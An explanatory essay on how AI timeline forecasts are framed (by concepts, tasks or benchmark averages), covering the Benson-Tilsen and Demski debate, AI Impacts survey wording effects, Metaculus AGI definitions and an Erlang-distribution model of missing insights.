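# Forecasting AI Timelines from Concepts, Tasks or Benchmark Averages

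## What are the three ways of framing a forecast?

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level or have a stated effect. A rough example is a 50% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2060. People who plan AI safety research use such forecasts to choose between projects, since a project that needs twenty years is of little use if the event will probably come in five.

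Forecasters disagree about the dates and also about the terms in which to state a forecast. Some hold that a forecast must refer to an underlying ability, such as forming new concepts. Others reply that referring to such an ability adds nothing they could check, and they work from the tasks AI can complete or from an average over many tests. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated whether anyone should be confident that powerful AI is near. Demski admitted that his median date for superintelligence depended on whom he had talked to last. It was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen, who forecasts from concepts, but less than ten years away after conversations with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who doubts that the concept question matters much.

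### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that a developer trains on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further, and Demski picks out two kinds of further training. The first uses human judgments of which answers are better, and arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. The second uses problems whose answers a computer can grade, and arrived with the "reasoning" models of September 2024. General-purpose AI, the wider term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

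An AI agent is usually an LLM connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can take a series of steps toward a goal. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition, and recent work treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time.

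A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. The paper measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected error in that gap. The smaller the result, the less the test can separate the leading models. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks studied showed saturation. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models pass the human level, because their scores may still differ clearly from one another. If the top models cluster at a low score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better kind of model may end. Saturation matters to forecasters because scores on a saturated test level off even while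 models keep improving.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Benson-Tilsen uses the term for a system that would have very large effects on the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful things. In a 2024 discussion he joined, another participant argued that AGI had existed since at least 2022, because ChatGPT was artificial, general and an intelligence. A date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using.

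### The parts of a forecast

Every timeline forecast has a target, which is the event it predicts, and an indicator, which is what the forecaster measures today to predict it. A bridge assumption connects the two. The forecast also includes a probability, either a single number for one date or a curve over many dates.

Demski's side of the 2025 debate shows how the parts fit together. His target, as Benson-Tilsen understood it, was a general intelligence that improves itself quickly and without bound, and he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. One of his indicators was a rough school level for each model's writing and knowledge. He placed GPT-1 (2018) at elementary school, GPT-2 (2019) at middle school, GPT-3 (2020) at high school, GPT-4 (2023) at the level of an undergraduate in every subject at once, and Claude 3 Opus (2024) at graduate school. His bridge assumption was that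 models would keep improving, since it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level.

Benson-Tilsen disputed the inference from the grades to the forecast, not the grades themselves. He pointed out that the models learn mostly from text that humans wrote, so progress could well stall within the human range. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had written it. He kept his forecast but defended the inference differently, arguing that companies had already changed their training methods twice in ways that raised the limit set by human text, and that he expected them to do so again.

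Bridge assumptions often go unstated, which was Benson-Tilsen's main complaint about confident short forecasts. He reconstructed the usual argument as a step from "AI now performs many new tasks" to "current research programs will soon produce AI that succeeds at truly novel tasks", and asked what justified the step. He suggested several possible answers. Perhaps the tasks that AI masters have been getting steadily more novel, and the trend will continue. Perhaps AI need not be creative itself if it can help human researchers build a creative system within a few years. Or perhaps it is already fully creative. Forecasters can therefore cite the same newly mastered tasks but need different further evidence. Those who rely on the first answer need evidence about a trend in novelty, while those who rely on the second need evidence about how much AI speeds up human research.

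### One target, three forecasts

Three hypothetical forecasters each give an even chance that AI can do the work of AI researchers by 2032. Here, that means a company could hand all of its AI research to AI systems without slowing down. The date is invented, and it is the same for all three because none of these ways of reasoning implies a particular date.

The concept-based forecaster starts from the fact that research sometimes requires a new idea, such as having a program learn a game by playing against itself. She then asks whether AI can form such ideas, or when it will. She gives an even chance by 2032 because she thinks somebody has about an even chance of building such a system by then. A colleague who believes current training methods already produce the ability would name an earlier year, and one who believes several discoveries about intelligence are still missing would name a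 much later one. All three assume that lacking this ability is what keeps AI from doing the job, and that the rest of the work will follow once AI has it.

The task-based forecaster lists the tasks AI researchers do: reading the literature, picking a question, writing the code, running the experiment, finding out why it failed, and interpreting the result. He records which of these AI can complete, how reliably, and how that set has grown each year. If the growth continues, AI will be able to complete every task on the list around 2032. The bridge assumption is that the list covers the job, and that AI will become able to do the tasks nobody knows how to test at roughly the same pace as the tasks people do test.

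The third forecaster uses a single score instead of a list. The score combines results on dozens of benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI does. She plots it against release dates and extends the line. She then decides what score would correspond to the ability to replace researchers and reads off the year when the line reaches it. She assumes that the line will hold and that some point on it corresponds to that ability. The second assumption is easy to overlook because nothing on the chart shows which score, if any, that would be.

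The three methods can lead to different updates from the same news. Suppose a person designs an experiment, and a new model can spend a week building, running and debugging it without help, while the previous model lost track after a day. The task-based forecaster immediately moves his date closer. The benchmark average may barely change, since this is only one of the many skills it covers. The concept-based forecaster can reasonably keep her date, because a person supplied the idea.

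If a model trained on a small fraction of the usual text matched today's systems, forecasters who track benchmark averages or tasks would have little to record, because its scores would be no higher and it would complete no new tasks. The result could matter to a forecaster who tracks concepts. People use sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level, as one sign of whether a system forms ideas or mostly absorbs them. Benson-Tilsen has written that he would be very surprised to see modern language performance soon from a thousandth of the human data, but also that high sample efficiency would not by itself convince him that AGI was about to arrive. Even a forecaster who tracks concepts would therefore update only partially.

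If several new models in a row land well above the trend line, the third forecaster shortens her timeline. The other two will ask which benchmarks produced the jump. A gain that comes mostly from exam questions is weak evidence that models can run experiments, and perhaps no evidence that they can come up with new ideas. Likewise, a slowdown in the average matters less to a task-based forecaster if models keep learning to do the research tasks on his list.

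### Where the dispute took this form

In December 2024, the writer Kaj Sotala asked for the strongest arguments that AGI was very close on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people who work on AI risk post. He had seen many users predict AGI in five years or less, usually explaining only that they had thought about it a lot, trusted people at the AI companies, or had an intuition from recent progress. He noted that only a minority of researchers held this view. In a poll of 138 researchers at a 2024 workshop, 16.6% chose five years or less.

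The forecaster Eli Lifland answered by starting from a benchmark of research engineering tasks and adding estimates for the gaps between that benchmark and real research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the benchmark's tasks were not the kind of research that produces new paradigms and concepts. He argued that if AGI needs such research, automation runs into a chicken-and-egg problem, because AI would speed up the routine work and leave the decisive part to humans.

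Kokotajlo, who worked with Lifland and broadly shared his argument, replied that new concepts could be added to the list of gaps but would be a mediocre addition. He doubted that the distinction between old and new concepts would hold up under philosophical scrutiny or further progress in machine learning. He also asked why this gap should take years to cross once AI had made the rest of research five times faster. When others pressed him, he said the burden of proof was on whoever thought the distinction important, because experts had repeatedly named things that LLMs could never do, and LLMs had done them a year or two later. He asked whether the distinction was all-or-nothing or a matter of degree and, if it was a matter of degree, how anyone could measure progress and how they knew there had been none.

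Benson-Tilsen thought the burden of proof lay with those who claimed that computers had gone from lacking the core algorithms of intelligence to having them. He accused Kokotajlo of an argument that would "mush all capabilities together into one dimension" and then extrapolate the upward trend. By that standard, he said, the search engine would have looked like an enormous leap, because a computer that displays a poem seems to have learned to write poetry if you ignore the fact that a human wrote it. Kokotajlo denied that this was his argument. He wrote that he had a more refined way of thinking about capabilities and did not yet accept Benson-Tilsen's.

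One example from the thread shows why the two sides had trouble settling their disagreement. Byrnes had offered belief propagation, a method for calculating with probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982, as an idea that had depended on insight. It didn't need a fast computer, and he doubted that large numbers of automated engineers would have produced it sooner. The statistician Radford Neal answered that Robert Gallager had invented the method around 1960 for decoding error-correcting codes, and that he himself had recognized in 1996 that the two were the same. Neal took this to suggest that AI could speed up research just by linking known ideas. Another participant thought the breakthrough was the general method, which neither inventor had at first. The case can therefore count as either a new concept or a missed connection between known ideas, and which one a forecaster chooses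 affects how much research they think AI could automate.

The three-way contrast comes from a later comment by Benson-Tilsen. Asked how people respond to his doubts about LLMs, he said that some deny that "concepts" exist, for instance by turning to performable tasks, or by pointing at rising benchmarks and calling "all benchmarks" a good enough category for prediction. He cited Kokotajlo's side of the exchange as an example but added that Kokotajlo's actual position was more complex. Kokotajlo had in fact asked for a way to measure the thing that Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes cared about, without denying that concepts exist or proposing to forecast from an average. The benchmark-average position, in this bare form, is Benson-Tilsen's description of his opponents.

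He also listed replies that use concepts to argue for short timelines. Some people told him that the training process can already acquire whatever concepts it needs. Others told him that recombining the concepts humanity already has would be enough to start rapid self-improvement.

The debate continued in 2026, when *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that needing a new paradigm would not mean AGI is far off. Five years passed between the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and ChatGPT, but the post attributes most of that time to scaling up, which the industry has since done. A paradigm invented in 2030 could have enormous computing power behind it almost at once.

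### What to predict and what to measure

Some of these arguments are about the target and some are about the indicator, and the participants did not always distinguish between the two. Benson-Tilsen's definition of AGI requires the ability, so a machine that had huge effects without it would not count. Lifland's target was a large speedup in AI research, which could in principle happen whether or not the machine forms new concepts. Two people with these targets can agree about every fact and still give different dates.

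Byrnes's objection concerns the indicator. A forecaster can define the event to predict as "AI does the work of AI researchers", without mentioning concepts, and still think the best clue to its date is whether AI comes up with new ideas. Another forecaster may care only about when machines will form concepts as people do, but try to predict that from a benchmark trend because they have nothing better to use.

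A forecast's target has to be something people can recognize when it happens, and it should be the thing they care about. An indicator has to be measurable now and has to predict the target. Kokotajlo's demand for a scale is fair for an indicator, but it does not show that the ability is unreal or unimportant. Byrnes gave a reason to doubt that engineering tasks predict the arrival of AGI, but they may still predict something less ambitious, such as the automation of engineering.

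## How much does the wording of the target change the forecast?

Two descriptions of what sounds like the same event can produce forecasts about 70 years apart. The research group AI Impacts found this gap when it surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had all recently published in one of six leading AI venues.

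### Every task or every occupation

The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. The task question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

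Each person saw one of the two questions, chosen at random. More people got the task question, which received 1,714 answers, compared with 774 for the occupation question. Random assignment should have made the two groups' views similar, so a large difference in their answers must come from the questions or what came before them.

Half of each group gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20, and 40 or 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047 for the task question, 24 years after the survey, and in 2116 for the occupation question, 93 years after the survey.

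The year 2116 partly reflects the curve fitting, since half the respondents answered only about the next 50 years. But the gap also appears in the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of automation, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 50% within 40 years for tasks, but only 10% within 50 years for occupations. Adamczewski also found that opinion about occupations was polarized. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the probability of full automation near 0% and another put it near 100%, so few respondents gave answers close to the average.

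*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same pattern in AI Impacts' first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The gap was 77 years in that survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

### Single tasks

The survey also covered 39 specific tasks. Each respondent saw four and estimated when each would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year if it tried. On average, respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions were working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years), replicating a machine learning paper (12), wiring a new house (17), researching and writing a machine learning paper (19), proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (22) and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27).

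AI has since done some of the 39 tasks. Respondents in 2023 expected it to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, by about 2025, and models could do this by 2024 at the latest. Respondents thought building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning an open language model each had a 50% chance of being feasible for AI by 2028. Coding agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI can very likely do both now.

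Whether AI has completed the mathematical tasks depends on their exact wording. AI has to solve the long-standing problem "without more input from humans", so a strict judge would not count a proof that a mathematician and a model found together. The theorem-proving task requires AI to prove theorems routinely and to choose them itself, so a single impressive proof would not be enough.

The averages also seem inconsistent with each other, because respondents expected machines to do *every* task by 2047 but to solve an open mathematical problem only by 2050. Each individual may still have been consistent, since most people who answered the question about every task never saw the one about mathematics. Some may also have thought that such problems were beyond humans, in which case a machine could match human workers without solving one.

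### Why the gap is a puzzle

An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks. Either way, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so full automation of labor should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents put full automation decades later, and Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

The gap might arise because only the task question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who expected a catastrophe to set science back would therefore give later dates for occupations. A former AI Impacts employee thought this explanation unlikely in *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post about the gap. The task dates are close enough that a nuclear war or a far worse pandemic probably would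 not come first, and few respondents are likely to have read the questions closely enough to notice the difference.

Respondents may also have answered the occupation question as if it asked when companies would actually replace their workers. The instructions ruled this out, but the phrase "full automation of labor" suggests it. Even specialists have read it this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents typically spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey and could easily have made the same mistake. If this accounts for the whole gap, though, they made the remarkable prediction that people will go on holding jobs for some 70 years after machines could do all of them better and more cheaply.

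The LessWrong post favors a third explanation, that people understood "task" too narrowly. They may have thought only of mental work, or only of work with clear instructions and a definite end. A surgeon or a manager also has responsibilities that nobody could write down as a list of such tasks. The order of the questions may have encouraged this reading. People who got the task question first saw four sample tasks, most of which the group expected AI to be able to do within a decade. People who got the occupation question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last AI could do. The group expected AI to take longer to replace surgeons and AI researchers than to do any of the 39 tasks.

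In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, which suggests that including the hardest tasks can double the forecast time. A question that directs people's attention to the hardest jobs could plausibly lengthen forecasts too.

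The post suggests testing this explanation by checking whether people who happened to get harder sample tasks also gave later dates for "every task". Anyone could run this test, because the anonymized answers are available through AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Jakub Growiec suggested a different motive in a comment on the post. Automating all tasks would include automating every managerial and political decision, which he equates with AI taking over. He thinks some respondents gave very late dates because they resisted that idea. The survey data probably can't confirm this, and respondents should have resisted the task question too, since "every task" includes those decisions.

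These explanations are compatible, and the polarized answers fit a mixture of them. If some respondents thought the occupation question was about feasibility and others thought it was about adoption or physical work, their answers would probably form two clusters.

### What the gap implies about the experts

In the LessWrong discussion of December 2024, Lukas Gloor took the gap as a sign that the respondents had not thought carefully about the question. The survey gives this view some support. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Their dates also depended on how the question was asked, which should make no difference. People who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

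Sotala, who had started the discussion, read the result more charitably. Researchers may know quite well what current systems lack and still be bad at predicting when those gaps will close. Such predictions require a judgment about how fast the whole field will move, as well as knowledge of the technology. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

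The dates deserve little weight on either reading. If Gloor is right, the respondents' doubts about current AI may be as unconsidered as their dates, whereas if Sotala is right, their explanations of what is missing still deserve careful attention. Both arguments are limited by the random assignment, because nobody answered both questions. The gap shows that wording affects forecasts across the group, but not how many individuals would have contradicted themselves.

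### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In *FAQ*, an October 2025 post about the survey's methods, Grace (2025) wrote that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had posted none of them on its blog by May 2026.

The most recent large source, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

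Both dates are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. It then asked when this would happen *if* it did. A person who held exactly the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), not the 50% implied by a headline that experts expect AGI by 2050. Their overall probability would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would be between 2050 and 2065, since the experts' conditional figure is 75% by 2065.

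The panel's target is easier than the AI Impacts task question in that it omits physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than the worker. But it also requires that somebody be selling the system and that most of the panel agree it qualifies, which makes it harder. The experts' date is still three years later than the AI Impacts date, despite two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two groups also differ, so the wording may not be the only cause.

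| Survey | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI can automate 90% of paid human tasks | about 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI can automate 99% of paid human tasks | about 2068 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
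| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

A question about what a panel will agree on has a clear answer, but people can misread the forecast. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that these are different quantities. A panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report and *Introducing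 LEAP*, the post that had announced it.

### "AGI" and "transformative AI" as targets

These surveys at least defined their targets, but many forecasts name only "AGI". In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere cites a colleague who knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise. When forecasters don't define the term, the average of their dates has no clear meaning.

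The term "transformative AI" was meant to avoid arguments about intelligence by defining AI by its effects. The usual definition is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Suppose the AI of 2030 would take ten years to cause such a change, while the AI of 2031 would take one. The 2031 system would transform the world first, although the 2030 system would eventually have done so on its own, and the definition does not settle which year to predict. The date also depends on laws, investment and how quickly businesses adapt, so two people who agree on what every future AI system will be able to do can still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

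The weakness of precise targets is that they can miss what people care about. A target that requires AI to be able to wire a house, for example, might be met years after AI has taken over AI research or caused a disaster. Measures of automation can also mislead when the work changes. In Sempere's example, a company designs a new restaurant around what machines do well, and a cook at an old restaurant may lose their job even though the cook's tasks were never automated. He favors asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, though he admits this costs more and bores the forecasters.

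### Targets made from lists of tasks

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has tried to define AGI with lists of tasks. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things. It must pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a defunct contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people. It must correctly answer at least 90% of a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and outscore three quarters of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

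A person who could pass all four tests could probably learn an office job, but the inference is much weaker for a machine. A developer could train a system specifically for these tests, and it could meet the criteria without being able to do any job from start to finish. The question partly addresses this problem by requiring a unified system, one that can, for instance, explain its answer to an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game. That requirement excludes four separate programs joined together, but still allows a single model with narrow training.

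A second Metaculus question has harder requirements. The system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, assemble a complicated model car from a kit, do well in every subject of a broad exam benchmark, and solve interview-style programming problems. The conversation is the most demanding requirement because the judges can ask about anything, but it cannot show whether a system could run a six-month research project. A concept-based forecaster would add that nothing on the list requires a new idea.

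A question based on a list can also stay open after the event that people feared or hoped for has happened. A system that had taken over most AI research might be unable to build the model car, or its owner might never have it try. In the journal version of their survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that the median Metaculus date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Such a shift may mean that forecasters became more confident about general ability, or only about the listed items. A longer list would be harder to satisfy by narrow training, but each new item could also delay the answer for an unimportant reason.

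## What is the case for forecasting from concepts?

Benson-Tilsen set out his case in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) and defended it two years later in his debate with Demski. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that AGI will arrive within ten years, though he accepts that it could come soon. His claim covers only AGI as he defines it, a machine that works out how to work things out. He thinks a narrower machine, such as one that only searches for ways to build things atom by atom, could threaten humanity without meeting that definition.

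### The argument in steps

The essay and the debate together give an argument in five steps:

1. A strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how to search, learn and think. Those that people already have include probability distributions and gradient descent, which improves a system through many small corrections.
2. People have found only a few of these ideas. A computer does not contain the rest by default, just as a heap of steel is not a bridge.
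3. Developers train AI mainly on tasks that are short, easy to score and well documented. Success at such tasks is weak evidence that a system has the missing ideas.
4. More success of this kind therefore does not show that AGI is close.
5. Without better evidence, nobody knows how much is missing, so forecasters should spread their probability over many decades.

Evolution is Benson-Tilsen's main example of what it takes to produce a mind. It varied many parts of the brain's design over a very long time and selected for how well the whole animal did. A genetic change that helped only after twenty years of learning could spread as easily as one that sped up a reflex. AI developers, by contrast, get most of their feedback from short tasks and small test runs. He expects them to be about a million times faster than evolution, but to build systems that are strong at whatever is quick to measure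 and weak elsewhere.

Demski objected that the heap-of-steel reasoning would also have implied that bridges were a long way off. Another participant answered that bridges were indeed a long way off for most of the time before anyone built one. Demski's better point is that the odds change once people have the steel and are trying to build a bridge. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but said that predicting when they will finish still requires knowing what it takes to build the first bridge and how much of that the builders have worked out.

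Some forecasters try to avoid this question by looking at computing power. Benson-Tilsen quotes an interview in which Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, points out that developers are increasing computing power about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. Shulman argues that the chance of AGI in any given year is therefore unusually high, because developers are moving quickly through the range of amounts that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen says this argument holds only if every necessary input is growing. One of those inputs is original thinking about intelligence, which he says has grown much less. He argues that many new researchers work on variations of existing ideas, and that adding people barely speeds up a series of insights when each depends on the last.

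Others say that the old obstacles to AGI are gone and that they see no new ones. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge doesn't stay up merely because nobody can see a reason for it to fall. Kokotajlo had offered him the counterexample of animal breeders, who get results without understanding how their animals work inside. But breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work, and AI developers have no working minds to choose from. If they could start from computer copies of human brains, Benson-Tilsen would expect AGI substantially sooner.

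### Two meanings of "concept"

People in this debate use "concept" to mean either a research idea that people need to discover to build AGI or a concept that a model forms for itself, as a child forms the concept of a chair.

The two are related, because Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing research ideas are largely about how to make a machine that forms its own concepts. But a forecaster can accept one view and reject the other. Someone might agree that today's models form few concepts but expect larger models to form more with the same training, in which case no research idea is missing. Another forecaster might think research ideas are missing but expect models to help people find them quickly, even if those models form no concepts.

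When discussing a model's concepts, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "originary" ideas from copied ones. A person has an idea in an originary way if their grasp of it began with them. The idea need not be new to the world, so someone who independently reinvents an old theorem has also had an originary idea. He says that children mostly learn to think of chairs on their own and then attach the word "chair" to the idea they already have, and that language models don't do this.

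This distinction answers a commenter's objection that it seems unfair to expect a machine to advance a field before calling it intelligent, since very few humans ever do. Benson-Tilsen replied that nearly every child has the ability he means. Children rarely produce anything new because earlier people found the easy ideas first, but they build their picture of the world by roughly the same process as a scientist. For his purposes, a brilliant scientist and an ordinary child therefore differ less from each other than either does from a language model.

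The distinction also makes his indicator hard to observe. A copied idea and a reinvented one can look identical, so a forecaster needs to know how the model got the idea, and it may not be possible to test for that.

### From performance to understanding

A person who talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can probably also recognize a familiar structure in a new setting, and can add or remove a property and have some sense of which facts still hold. In *Views on when AGI comes*, Benson-Tilsen argues that inferring these other abilities from sensible talk is sound for people but fails for language models.

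He says it fails because developers optimize models for the same performance that people use as evidence of understanding. Many of the better signs of understanding take a long time to show, are hard to score and appear in few written examples. Training therefore improves the visible signs much more than the ability that normally produces them. He suspects this is why many people find language models more impressive than image generators, though he considers the two comparable achievements. People were used to computers making intricate pictures, but until recently every long, sensible text had come from someone who understood it.

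He concludes that most people have learned only half the lesson of language models. They saw a machine hold a conversation and decided it must be surprisingly intelligent, but they should also have decided that conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski largely agreed. He had expected a machine that could talk this well to understand much more, and was surprised that it didn't.

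Demski also had an example that supported Benson-Tilsen. He used a model as an interactive textbook on category theory and found no errors in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the material in a slightly unusual way. He said this in mid-2025 and had not tried the exercise with a reasoning model, so the example is out of date as a description of what AI can do in mathematics. A commenter later pointed Benson-Tilsen to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had helped solve. Benson-Tilsen replied that this changed his mind very little, because proving something new is a much broader category than coming up with a concept that mathematicians then want to use.

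His answer is consistent with the 2025 debate, where he predicted that language models probably wouldn't come up with many interesting mathematical concepts of their own in the next few years. But it also shows that a forecaster who accepts the argument, and so treats success at scorable tasks as weak evidence, has to disregard most of the evidence that exists.

### What the search engine shows

Benson-Tilsen later wrote that he would add the search engine example he had used against Kokotajlo to his essay, as a case of induction on a vague category such as "has capabilities". Someone who looked only at the poems a search engine displayed might have predicted that computers would soon write novels. That would have been a bad prediction, because search engines only find existing poems, however much they improve.

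A trend supports a forecast only if whatever caused the trend will keep operating and can produce the predicted result. The category "has capabilities" groups things with very different causes, so growth in the whole group is weak evidence about any particular member.

Unlike search engines, language models can write a poem that appears nowhere in their training data, so the example doesn't show that they merely retrieve text. It leaves open how far they go beyond retrieval, which Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about. Demski cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code without having been shown it. Demski took this as a small amount of genuine concept formation. Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only attached a new label to elements they already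 had. Demski worried that this kind of reply could be repeated forever, with "creativity" always meaning whatever AI had not yet done.

Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. The water was once an inch deep and is now several feet deep, so it seems reasonable to worry that it will soon spill over. Benson-Tilsen answered that somebody had opened another dam upstream, which was now fully open. He meant that much of the recent progress came from absorbing what humans had written, which developers can do only once. Demski replied that this water was still coming in, and that it might set off another surge by letting AI collect and apply everything researchers have already discovered.

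Benson-Tilsen's own analogy was a carriage. Doubling the number of horses pulling it from one to two to four to eight doesn't mean that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but that took engines and other inventions. The analogy works against confidence in any particular method, such as the one behind language models, but less well against the trend, because somebody who extrapolated the power of vehicles without caring how they worked would have done fairly well. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* similarly argues that if language models stop improving, the next method will probably take over where they left off and progress at about the same rate.

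### Probabilities and missing ideas

In July 2023, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% over the 45 years after that. His median was around 2075. He allowed for much later dates because AGI might be extremely hard to build, civilization might collapse, or people might agree not to build it. He called the numbers rough guesses and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take, except that people did not seem to have enough yet. In the comments on the 2025 debate, he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at around 0.5 to 1%.

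He also suggested how to build a proper model. It would start from the Erlang distribution, which describes how long it takes for a given number of events to happen if they occur at random but at a steady average rate. Here the events are insights. If *k* insights are missing and *r* arrive per year on average, the chance of having all of them within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*) × [1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2! + … + (*rt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

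Suppose one insight arrives every five years on average. Over ten years, *rt* is 2 and e^(−2) is about 0.135. If two insights are missing, the chance of finding both is 1 − 0.135 × (1 + 2), or about 59%. If five are missing, the sum in brackets is 7 and the chance of finding all five is about 5%.

| Insights missing | Chance within ten years, one insight every 5 years | Chance within ten years, one insight every 2.5 years |
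|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody can be certain how many insights are missing until somebody has built AGI, and finding one does not reveal how many remain. Benson-Tilsen therefore proposed a mixture, in which the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible number and averages the resulting forecasts. But the answer then depends heavily on which numbers the forecaster considers. If one insight arrives every five years, a forecaster who thinks any number from one to five is equally likely should give AGI a 40% chance within ten years, while one who considers any number from one to twenty equally likely should give it 10%.

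This is a problem for the last step of his argument. Not knowing how much is missing is a good reason to avoid both 1% and 99%, but it doesn't by itself lead to 3 to 10%. A forecaster who gives that range also has to believe that many insights are missing or that each takes a long time. Two missing insights that take an average of 31 years each would reproduce his forecast quite closely, with 4% after ten years, about 8% after fifteen and an even chance after 52. Assuming that any number of missing insights from one to twenty is equally likely, at five years each, gives a fairly similar curve. These assumptions describe very different states of AI research, and we can't tell from his published probabilities which, if either, he has in mind.

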